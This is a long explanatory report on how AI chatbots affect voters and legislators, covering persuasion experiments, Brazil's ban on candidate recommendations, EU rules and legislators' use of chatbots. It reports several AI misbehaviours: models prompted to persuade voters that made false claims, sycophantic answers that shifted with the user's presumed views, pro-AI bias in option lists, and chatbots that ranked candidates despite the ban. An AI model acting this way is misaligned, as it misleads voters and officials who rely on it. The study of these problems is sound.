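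A second purpose-built tool may have affected whether people vote. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Those who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased, and reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than turnout records, because more people say they will vote than do. A tool can also seem trustworthy without being accurate, although this one drew on non-partisan sources.

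Ordinary chatbots have done about as well as search engines at helping people tell true claims from false ones. The AI Security Institute asked 2,858 people in the UK to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Participants then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This held even when the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more persuasive. The sessions were short, and the institute leaves long-term effects to future research.

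Comparing chatbots with search is most useful for policy, because a voter without a chatbot will usually search the web or do nothing. If the two teach people equally well, the only arguments for chatbots are that they are convenient and that they reach people who would not otherwise have looked. Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University who worked with Sevi, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a year earlier he would have recommended a search engine over a chatbot, but that chatbots were becoming more accurate.

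The Dutch chatbot that explains a questionnaire's statements is a more modest tool. Users of such questionnaires struggle to understand roughly one statement in five. Few look anything up, and some click "neutral" when they mean they have no opinion. This can change their result, because StemWijzer compares a neutral answer with the parties' positions but leaves "no opinion" out of the calculation.

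Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026), in *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, first gave 93 students a copy of StemWijzer, with or without a chatbot, during the 2023 Dutch campaign. The students with the chatbot gave fewer neutral and no-opinion answers and found the tool easier to use. They also felt they knew more, but they did no better on factual questions and were no more likely to say they would vote. A second study, of 144 people from more varied backgrounds, largely repeated these results, with the same effects among people who knew a lot about politics and people who knew little. In a third study, of 159 people during the 2024 European elections, they compared the chatbot with ordinary buttons that opened an explanation. Users rated the two about equally but asked for information more often with the buttons.

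With samples this small, Kamoen and colleagues could easily have missed a modest gain in factual knowledge. Even so, it is a concern when people feel better informed but are not. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, described the same risk to NPR, saying that a chatbot may select material that supports the way a voter already leans, so that "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

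### Chatbots told to persuade

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published the largest experiments on whether chatbots can change political opinions. In both sets of experiments, the researchers told the chatbots to persuade participants.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposing voters moved around ten points.

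The models persuaded people mainly with facts and evidence, and psychological tricks played little part. Some of the claims they presented as facts were false. In all three countries, the models arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the candidate on the left.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) covers nearly 77,000 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. It measures agreement with policy statements, not support for candidates. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with information, while tailoring the argument to the individual added little. A model optimised for persuasion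 moved people who initially disagreed with it by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. A month after a conversation, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told GPT-4o to fill its arguments with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A model that has to produce many facts in support of one side presumably runs out of accurate ones and starts to exaggerate. This result and the AI Security Institute's finding that people learned as much from a persuasive chatbot as from a search engine can both be true, because the institute tested belief in a fixed set of claims, and a chatbot can mislead people about many others.

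### What this implies for ordinary advice

These experiments show what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to promote one side, but not that an ordinary chatbot shifts votes when a voter asks for help. The best evidence on neutral chatbots, from Sevi's team, suggests that they don't. A chatbot's instructions seem to matter more than the technology, and voters normally can't see them. The company that runs the chatbot can change them at any time, and so can a campaign that builds its own chatbot. Some researchers and AI companies already expect campaigns to build them.

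A chatbot could also persuade voters without being instructed to. If a steady supply of facts is what changes minds, the candidate with more facts on the web has an advantage. Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, discussed his Senate race with ChatGPT for NPR. On immigration, it detailed the record of the sitting senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It had found less about the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and wrote that it had avoided assigning her standard Democratic positions without evidence. That was right, but it left Johnson with much more to consider about Capito than about Fetty Anderson. Velez expects current tools to favour candidates who are prominent in the local press and on social media. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, campaign strategists have begun publishing more material online in chatbot-friendly formats such as bullet points.

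David Rand, a Cornell professor who worked on both persuasion papers, also warns that AI tends to mirror the user's own biases. If so, ordinary advice may strengthen voters' existing views more often than it changes them. That would affect election results less, but it would not help voters make the informed choices the tools are supposed to support.

Chatbots may also sway voters more in minor contests. Americans had firm opinions of Trump and Harris by the autumn of 2024, and the chatbots shifted them only slightly. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, and Lin and colleagues also found large effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. A chatbot might sway people a good deal in a school board election, where most voters start with no opinion. This is a guess from the pattern, since none of the experiments covered such a race.

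At present levels of use, the overall effect on a national election would still be limited. If 5% of voters ask a chatbot, as in the UK, and it moves all of them four points in the same direction, the average across the electorate shifts by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. That could decide a very close race, and the shift would be larger if many more voters relied on the same chatbot.

### Brazil's ban

Brazil has the strictest rule. Its Superior Electoral Court organises elections, judges disputes about them, and issues resolutions before each election on how the law will apply. Resolution 23.755, from March 2026, bars providers of AI systems from ranking, recommending or prioritising candidates, parties or coalitions. Providers also may not express an opinion or show an electoral preference, even if a user asks for one. Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI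 Election*, point out that the resolution does not define "chatbot" or address AI companions or small foreign companies with no office in Brazil.

Lawyers disagree about how far the court's powers reach. Fernando Neisser, an electoral lawyer, told Courthouse News (*Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice*) that a resolution may fill in the details of a law but cannot create a new offence or penalty, although Congress gave the court wider authority over digital technology in 2009. Ana Paula de Barcellos, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, called AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory". The court can have a social media post removed within an hour or two, partly because it has worked with the big platforms since 2018. It had no such relationship with OpenAI, and Neisser doubted it would have one in time for the election.

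Within weeks, reporters for AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the best candidates were, and all three ranked them. ChatGPT listed Romeu Zema, a former state governor, and Tarcísio de Freitas, who had ruled out running, as the "technically" best options. President Lula ranked between second and fifth, and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, ranked last or did not appear. The resolution contains no specific sanctions. A lawyer told AFP that the court could order a daily fine, but it would have to set the amount case by case and the company could challenge it.

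ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, has tested compliance in several rounds. In July it asked seven chatbots questions such as "Who should I vote for?" According to Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026), 90% of the answers ranked candidates. Claude and Grok did so in 100% of their answers, ChatGPT in 94%, and Perplexity in 76%, the lowest share. Answers about state governors contained more hallucinations than answers about the presidency, particularly in the north and north-east.

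The 90% figure may overstate the defiance, because it depends on a very broad definition. ITS Rio counts an answer as a ranking if it lists candidates in order, highlights one, or mentions only a few without explaining the choice. In one answer that the institute classed as a ranking, Claude declined to say whom to vote for and then gave an overview of the main contenders, beginning with the president. ITS Rio argues that the text after a refusal can still put candidates in order. That is true, but any text that names candidates puts them in some order, and a newspaper article on the five leading candidates would probably fail the same test.

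The dispute over definitions continued until the vote. By early September eleven platforms had sent the court the plans it required. *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that these plans included ways to avoid recommending a vote. Prosecutors investigating the technology companies asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms, according to *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). On 2 September the court's disinformation unit told the prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked for a candidate.

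Outside researchers were more critical than the court's unit. *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters, then pick one* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) describes a study of eight chatbots that contradicts the unit. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reports that an analysis of 18,360 answers from systems including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok found that the systems suggested candidates.

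Two days before the first round on 4 October, the research institute FGV released a survey with a milder result. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, writes that the chatbots avoided recommending anyone but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz adds that this order does not show a political preference. Lula was the sitting president and had led an August poll by 39% to 30%, which is reason enough to name him first. Naming him first might still violate a rule against "prioritising" candidates.

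The ban may have had some effect. In April, reporters got plain rankings by asking a simple question, but by October FGV found that chatbots avoided giving them. The methods differed too much to prove that the ban caused the change, and the September studies suggest that persistent users could still get a chatbot to name a candidate.

The ban on recommendations also does little to prevent factual errors. Between 24 June and 1 July, the campaign group Eko asked four chatbots the same 25 questions about the Brazilian election, posing as a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reports that Meta AI was partly or wholly wrong in 24% of its answers, ChatGPT and Grok in 12%, and Gemini in 8%. The mistakes included election deadlines and voters' rights. Missing a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake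 harms a voter more than hearing it suggest a candidate.

It also does not directly address the kind of persuasion described in the *Nature* and *Science* papers. A chatbot can comply with a ban on recommendations and still favour one side through the facts it selects. The Brazilian rule does forbid favouring a candidate, but an inspector would have to read a great many answers to prove that a chatbot had done so.

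### What the companies promise

In their 2026 statements, the companies emphasized neutrality more than refusing to recommend candidates. OpenAI referred NPR to a page on election safeguards, where it commits to monitoring bias and keeping ChatGPT politically neutral. It told AFP that ChatGPT is "trained not to favour candidates". Anthropic has said that answers on political topics should be balanced and help users "reach their own conclusions". Google promised less, telling AFP that Gemini responds to users' prompts and that the results do not necessarily reflect the company's views.

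An AI that promises neutrality can still give voters a good deal of advice. ChatGPT used to tell Adam Johnson it couldn't help when he raised politics. In September 2026 it told him that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate candidates "according to criteria you choose". Users can quickly get from such criteria to a recommendation for a specific candidate. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked for progressive groups' voter guides and for strategic options, and explained that she wanted to stop the Republican candidate for mayor, Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the city council.

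It is debatable whether Claude broke its maker's policy there. Taylor supplied the goal and Claude worked out which vote best served it, as a well-informed friend might have. She could have disputed its reasoning. This seems far less troubling than a chatbot volunteering a favourite when asked a neutral question, as ChatGPT did in Brazil in April. But the advice depended on Claude's judgement of who could beat Pratt, and on whether Taylor's goal was the only one worth considering. Pratt was eliminated, and Bass and Raman both reached the run-off.

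Companies could usefully distinguish values from facts. Two voters with different values should get different matches, because that is the purpose of matching, but they should get the same facts about each candidate and the same date for the election. Eko found that some answers changed with the political profile the user presented. A tester would want to know whether the facts changed or only the suggested candidate, because only a change in the suggested candidate may be correct.

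A stricter policy, of the kind the Dutch data protection authority prefers, would make the models refuse any request that could end in a recommendation. Taylor's case shows how hard this is to carry out. A chatbot that can discuss candidates can also compare them, and a comparison on the user's chosen criteria usually favors one candidate. To prevent that, a company would have to block most conversation about elections, including the kind that taught Sevi's participants where the parties stood.

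### Who loses from a ban

Erikson objects to Brazil's approach because of its effect on voters who know little about politics. A party platform is not much use to someone who doesn't know what to look for, and questionnaires seldom reach such people. A chatbot is available at any hour and can start from whatever the user knows, without making them feel stupid. On this view, a ban barely affects well-informed voters, who have other sources, but takes away the only source that some less-informed voters would have used.

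Some evidence supports this. Young voters are more enthusiastic about chatbots than older voters, and they are also less likely to vote or to identify with a party. Sevi's participants were young and unaffiliated, and they learned a lot. In the German test with Gemini, the people least interested in politics also stood to gain the most.

However, the people who most need help may not ask for it, so a tool that suits people with little interest in politics very well may still fail to reach them. In the US poll from May 2026, only 9% of voters who were undecided about the congressional elections expected to use a chatbot, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. Undecided voters were also less likely to use each of the other sources the pollsters asked about.

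The argument is also stronger against some bans than others. In the experiments where people gained knowledge, the tools mostly explained where parties stood or helped people research an issue. A narrow ban on naming a preferred candidate would still allow both. Voters would lose most of the benefit only if companies, unsure what counts as prioritising a candidate, stopped answering political questions altogether. ITS Rio's definition would encourage companies to do that. The German result is the main evidence that the recommendation itself has value, but it measures a hypothetical gain for survey respondents, none of whom saw Gemini's advice.

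Voters would therefore lose little from a ban that applied only to unprompted endorsements. They would lose more if the ban also covered matching on the user's own criteria. That broader ban would probably prohibit even a chatbot that used a published formula and a published table of positions, although this design avoids most of the faults that worry regulators.

### Audits and European law

Instead of the ban, Erikson would require the companies to adopt policies on voting advice, and independent auditors would test both the policies and the advice. Few voters would read the results, but journalists would, as they did with the Dutch authority's warning. Erikson suggests that where no regulator is suited to the job, governments or the companies could fund universities or civil society groups to do it and give them access to data.

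ITS Rio already does something close to this without special access. In each round, it asks chatbots a fixed set of questions, scores the answers and publishes reports. It also collects daily answers about the presidential and governors' races, and lets researchers, journalists and public bodies apply to use the archive. Nascimento (2026) argues in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that the Brazilian court's ban on recommendations lacked public tests like these to check whether chatbots obeyed.

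Brazil's experience also shows that an audit needs an agreed definition of a violation before it starts. Within about two months, one body found that 90% of answers broke the rule and another praised the chatbots' responsible behaviour. The evidence on harm suggests measuring factual errors, whether facts change with the user's politics, how much the chatbot says about each candidate, and how often it names a favourite when the user has given no criteria. The order in which it lists the candidates seems much less important.

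The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or people's voting behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards.

Most general chatbots probably fall outside the category because it depends on a system's "intended" purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. OpenAI and Anthropic offer general assistants and say they aim for neutrality, so on a plain reading ChatGPT and Claude are not high-risk systems, even when they recommend a party. A campaign's own persuasion chatbot clearly would be high-risk. A non-profit's election chatbot is a harder case, because its maker wants to inform voters and knows that information may influence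 them. The law could therefore place heavier duties on a carefully built tool with a few thousand users than on a chatbot that millions of voters consult.

High-risk status would not require an outside audit either, because providers in this category assess their own compliance. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Two other parts of EU law may do more. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and pay for an independent audit every year. Those requirements apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these services, which is easier to justify if the chatbot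 searches the web.

Advertising deserves separate rules because the persuasion experiments apply to it directly. OpenAI has been testing adverts in ChatGPT, and Erikson worries that chatbots could work sponsored political content into their answers or let campaigns tailor their message to narrow groups of voters. A chatbot that argued for whoever paid would be doing what the models in the *Nature* and *Science* papers did, except that the voter might not know. The EU already requires political adverts to disclose who paid for them and how they were targeted, and large platforms responded by refusing political advertising there. That might be acceptable for chatbots, since voters would lose only the paid persuasion.

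### A public table of party positions

Chatbots would have better information to draw on if an election authority published every party's and candidate's positions in machine-readable form. Velez similarly argues that chatbots should use a curated, verified database instead of whatever they find on the web.

The experiments on knowledge support this fairly well. Sevi's chatbot and the voter guide tested in California and Texas both relied on selected sources and had good results. Neither team compared its tool with the same model searching the open web, so we don't know how much of the benefit came from the sources. A table should help most in local contests. If one had existed in West Virginia, ChatGPT could have shown Fetty Anderson's own statement on immigration alongside Capito's record. Even a simple list of candidates would prevent some errors, such as recommending a man who has said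 he won't run.

Such a table would have the same weaknesses as manifestos and questionnaires, and candidates for minor offices might not reply. It would also leave out how politicians behaved in office, which is why one libertarian in Atlanta told ChatGPT to judge candidates for governor of Georgia by their voting history.

Companies could ignore the table too, unless a law or an auditor gave them a reason to use it. It would still help auditors, who now have to decide for themselves what each party stands for before they can call an answer wrong. With a published table, they could compare a chatbot's description of each party with the party's own answer and count the differences.

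## Research and policy advice for legislators

Legislators vote on hundreds of questions a year, on subjects from hospital funding to fishing quotas, and know only a few of these subjects well. They have always relied on aides, research services and lobbyists for information on the rest. Many legislators and their aides now ask chatbots too.

### What legislators and their staff ask for

Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, has no paid staff, so she uses language models for some of the work an aide would do. She uses them to summarize bills for colleagues and draft plain explanations for constituents. She has also used them to compare how other states protect the personal data they hold, especially when the federal government or a company wants it. That comparison led to her State Information Practices Act, a bill modeled on California's approach. She told McQue that the tools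 let a legislator "be in more places at one time". State lawmakers and lobbyists also use AI to transcribe hearings posted on YouTube, so that one person can follow hundreds of bills across several committees.

For someone in Priestley's position, the alternative to a chatbot is often no research at all, which is the best argument for using one. Nick Clark, writing for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, applies the argument to local councillors, who work part-time and have little time to question the piles of technical papers they receive from full-time officials. An AI tool that finds the weak points in a paper could make councillors less dependent on the officials they are supposed to supervise. People familiar with the US House gave a similar reason in The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), saying that the executive branch has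 adopted AI quickly and that a Congress that falls behind cannot oversee it properly.

Some members of Congress ask chatbots questions themselves rather than leaving it to their staff. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. Representative Mike Flood, while working on a housing bill that passed this year, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes. Congressional aides also use AI for more than finding facts, and one subcommittee used it to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions for them.

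FiscalNote sells a platform that predicts whether bills will pass, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). High accuracy would prove little, because most bills in Congress fail and a program that always predicted failure would nearly always be right. The forecasts are useful only if they identify the few bills that pass. A prediction that a bill will fail may also help cause the failure, if members stop backing the bill because of it. Predictions of a bill's effects are harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the bill.

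Use is rising quickly, though the surveys are small or mix different groups. Will Clark, a programme principal at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), announced at its 2025 summit that NCSL had found 20% of legislative staff using generative AI in their work in 2024 and 44% in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025). The 2024 survey had 79 responses from 40 states, so 20% is about 16 people. Clark thinks the real share is higher, because the respondents are people "willing to admit that they're using this", as quoted in stateoftheartgov's *A State of the Art Welcome*. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered an anonymous poll in March 2026 used AI in their legislative work.

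The largest survey, by the consultancy Penta Group, covered 2,060 US policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that 42% used AI for background research and 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier.

### Facts, options and recommendations

Flood's question about private equity was factual, and property records can settle it. He could instead have asked for options for what Congress could do about it, or for a recommendation on which option to support. A good recommendation would have depended on how much he cared about renters, homeowners and taxpayers.

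People worry most about recommendations and decisions. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a survey in the UK and Japan in which respondents were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing decisions to it. Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, wants to amend the state constitution so that AI cannot replace human decision-making in lawmaking, but she would let colleagues use it for research and for comparing and summarising laws.

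Much of the influence, however, comes from the list of options. Suppose a chatbot offers Flood a tax on large landlords, a cap on their purchases and a subsidy for new building. He will probably pick one of these or combine them. He can reject a recommendation he dislikes, but he may never think of an option the list leaves out, such as giving tenants the first right to buy. The wording matters too, because "a tax on corporate landlords" and "a tax on rental housing providers" could describe the same bill. An AI-made list of witnesses has a similar effect, because the witnesses largely determine which arguments a committee hears.

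Language models seem to favour some kinds of option, including AI itself. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked lists of five investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. AI-related options appeared in 75% of the lists, and usually came first when they appeared. This does not prove bias, because nobody can specify how often AI should appear. But the models also overestimated salaries in AI jobs by 11%, against 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. When the researchers changed only the job title, an AI title raised the estimate by about 10%.

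Trabelsi and colleagues did not test policy questions, but a legislator who asks how to shorten hospital queues or catch tax fraud might well get a list of options with an AI system at the top and a generous estimate of its benefits.

### Wrong legal advice in the European Parliament

AI tools can get even plain questions of law wrong. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a case that Alessandro Chiocchetti, the European Parliament's secretary-general, described at an event in November 2026. An AI tool had given a member (MEP) wrong legal advice, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove it. At the same event, Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, said that legal research done with AI cannot replace the judgement that hard decisions need.

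The two days spent refuting the answer matter more than the mistake. Human lawyers also give wrong advice, but they cannot produce it in seconds at almost no cost. If each of the Parliament's 720 members brought in one such answer a year, and each answer took one lawyer two days to refute, the work would take 1,440 days, or about seven lawyers working full time. Chiocchetti's officials were already worried about a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cited laws that do not exist.

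An invented law is fairly easy to expose, because a search won't find it. Advice that takes two days to refute is probably wrong in a subtler way, perhaps because it applies a real provision to a case the provision does not cover. To show that, a lawyer has to work out the right answer from scratch. A legislator who checks only that the cited laws exist would miss this kind of error.

### Second opinions in Sweden and South Korea

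Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, drew criticism in August 2025 after telling the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. In *AI in government?*, Thanh Danh (2025) quotes his examples: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reports that his spokesperson responded that Kristersson did not use sensitive information.

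That reply was about secrecy, while the complaint in the headline was about authority. Kristersson had a fair defence on authority. A prime minister should want comparisons with other countries and arguments against the government's plan from any adviser, and Kristersson still made the decision. Outsiders cannot tell how much the AI's answers influenced him, but the same is true of his human advisers.

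South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly cited a chatbot to win an argument. Critics had objected when he invited the heads of two new agencies, one for investigating serious crimes and one for prosecution, to cabinet meetings. The agencies might one day have to investigate him or his ministers. On 21 October 2026 he posted an answer from Google's Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answer, excluding the two officials would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president's authority.

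*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) describes how opposition politicians then questioned Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won asked whether the officials' attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and Gemini answered that it could create such a perception. Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Jang Dong-hyeok, the leader of the main opposition party, asked about Lee's own suspended criminal trials and reported that Gemini had answered that they should resume. Another party's former leader asked why the country did not simply replace the president with Gemini. Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked AI how to govern.

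The answers Lee and Kim received do not contradict each other. A president can have the legal power to invite an official and still be unwise to use it. Lee's question was mostly about the law and Kim's was about public confidence, yet each man presented the answer he got as if it settled the dispute.

The office's distinction between checking the law and asking how to govern is sensible, but the answer Lee posted went beyond the law and called his critics' argument sophistry, according to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese report based on the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*. When *Chosun Ilbo* asked Gemini whether the arrangement was right, Gemini replied that heads of investigative agencies are not, in principle, among those who attend, so even the description of the rules changed with the question. 이 (2026), in *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적*, records the objection that Lee could have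 published an official legal opinion instead.

Other leaders may conclude that it is safer not to disclose how they use AI. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, contrasts Lee with Donald Trump, who confirmed in September that he uses AI but would not explain how. Lee drew far more criticism for showing how he had used it.

### Flattery and overconfidence

Na's accusation concerns a known fault in language models called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. It probably comes partly from training, because developers adjust models towards answers that people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right. Priestley sees a particular danger for legislators, who often want evidence for a bill they already support. A model that infers this from the question will supply supporting evidence and may leave out the rest.

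A chatbot's policy advice can change with the user's presumed views, even if the user states none. Officials are sometimes advised to give a chatbot more context, such as which minister they are briefing. Marsh (2026) examined this practice in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, written for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch. AlgorithmWatch reports that in some tests, changing details such as the minister's name reversed the policy position that the chatbot presented as "based on the best available evidence". An aide who names a minister in the prompt may therefore receive that minister's presumed opinion presented as evidence.

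Overconfidence makes flattery harder to notice. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that speed and polish can seduce policymakers, and that language models do not show enough of the uncertainty that policy questions always involve. Tuberville said that you can't know whether ChatGPT is completely correct, but that it puts you "on the right path". A beginner in Medicare policy cannot tell whether the path is right, and an expert who would notice a confident mistake has less need to ask.

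### Suppliers with a stake in the law

The companies that make these models lobby on laws that affect their business, most obviously laws on AI. A legislator who asks ChatGPT about a bill on AI liability is consulting the product of a company the bill would regulate. Lobbyists have long provided research to legislators, but a legislator usually knows who is paying the lobbyist.

Priestley has tested this informally by asking a model for data on the harms AI may do to children, businesses and society. She half expected it to play down the risks and was surprised when it didn't. This is mildly reassuring, though she had asked about harms, so the model was likely to list them. A better test would compare how a model describes strict and lenient versions of the same AI bill, and check whether it gives the AI industry's objections more space than it gives to objections in other fields. Suppliers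 have the motive and opportunity to slant such answers, but so far there is no known case of one doing so.

If a supplier slanted its answers, a warning label might not help much. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot had as much influence when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people, but less effectively. Legislators know more about lobbying than the average investor, so they may be more suspicious.

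The European Parliament is building its own platform for sensitive work, the EPGenAI Hub, which keeps confidential files out of public tools. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it gives members access to models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. All four companies have an interest in European AI law, and running the software in-house does not change that. The choice of product also affects what staff can ask. The US House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, which refuses to criticise parties or politicians. That keeps it out of campaigning, but it could also hinder an aide who wants the case against a minister's record.

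### Whether officials defer to AI advice

Experiments so far suggest that people give AI advice a lot of weight, but not that they accept it blindly. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts about municipal tasks, saw recommendations and then revised their forecasts. When the recommendations came from two AI systems, participants kept about a third of the weight on their own first judgement. Someone who first guessed 60 and saw both systems recommend 90 would therefore revise their forecast to about ⅓ × 60 + ⅔ × 90 = 80. Giving the systems this much weight is reasonable only if they forecast better than the participant.

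Deference to a machine is more worrying if people defer to it more than they would to a human expert. Dutch researchers looked for this in three experiments, two with citizens and one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no evidence of it. In the citizen experiments, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype of the group concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, warns that officials who design policy with AI may develop automation bias or follow its advice selectively, and calls for more research.

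None of these experiments tested elected legislators, who usually have a position before they ask for advice. Selective use therefore seems a greater risk for them than blind obedience. They may accept an answer that supports the bill and ask again if it doesn't, as Lee and his opponents all more or less did.

### A working procedure

AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* offers guidelines for politicians, advisers and officials who use chatbots to inform decisions. A legislator without staff needs guidance short enough to follow on a busy day, which could be based on the known failures of chatbots.

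A legislator can start by asking an AI for the strongest case against the bill, in a new conversation that gives no hint of who is asking or what they want. Priestley could ask why a state should not restrict the sharing of its data, then ask why it should in a separate conversation, and compare the facts in the two answers. The arguments should differ, but if the facts differ too, at least one answer needs checking. It also helps to write down a few options before reading the AI's list, and to ask what the list has left out.

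Legislators and their staff should open every source a chatbot cites and check that the law exists, is still in force, and covers the case. If the chatbot gives no source for a claim, they should treat the claim as unverified until they find one.

Asking systems from different companies the same question can expose errors, especially when their answers differ. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the models learn from much of the same text. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overestimated salaries for AI jobs by more than salaries for other jobs, so a second model would not have corrected the first. On a bill about AI, at least one opinion should come from a person with no stake in the industry.

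A specialist should review anything the bill depends on, such as whether the legislature has the power to pass it. A lawyer can check more in the same time if the legislator sends a specific claim and its source instead of five pages of chatbot output. A campaign group such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Priestley consulted, may know the subject well, but its view does not replace a neutral lawyer's.

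Finally, legislators should keep a record of the exact question, the answer, the date and the name of the model, so that a colleague who doubts the advice can repeat the question or ask it with the opposite framing. Chad Dahl, who manages technology for the Washington State Legislature, told Route Fifty that officials need to consider how to track and record prompts.

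## Drafting and checking a bill

A legislator with good advice and a clear aim still needs a carefully worded bill, because small differences in wording determine who must do what. Drafters do much the same tasks on every bill, though seldom in a tidy order: they settle the policy, find the existing law, choose definitions, write the clauses that create duties and powers, amend other statutes, set dates and penalties, and check for conflicts. A general chatbot can produce text for all of this in about a minute, but some of that text will contain policy choices that nobody asked it to make.

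### Settling the policy

Suppose a legislator wants to give households $2,000 towards a new heating system. Wade Ballou, who headed the US House's Office of the Legislative Counsel from 2016 to 2024, thinks AI will overlook the question of whether such money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant", according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026).

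A request for "$2,000 of help with heating" could mean a grant, a tax credit, a deduction or an exclusion, and a chatbot may simply pick one. The choice makes a large difference. A grant pays every household $2,000. A credit reduces the tax a household owes, usually to no less than zero, so a household that owes $500 gains $500 and one that owes $20,000 gains the full $2,000. A $2,000 deduction reduces taxable income, so it is worth $200 to a household taxed at 10% and $600 to one taxed at 30%. An exclusion helps only if somebody else, such as an employer, pays for the heating, because it keeps that payment out of the household's taxable income.

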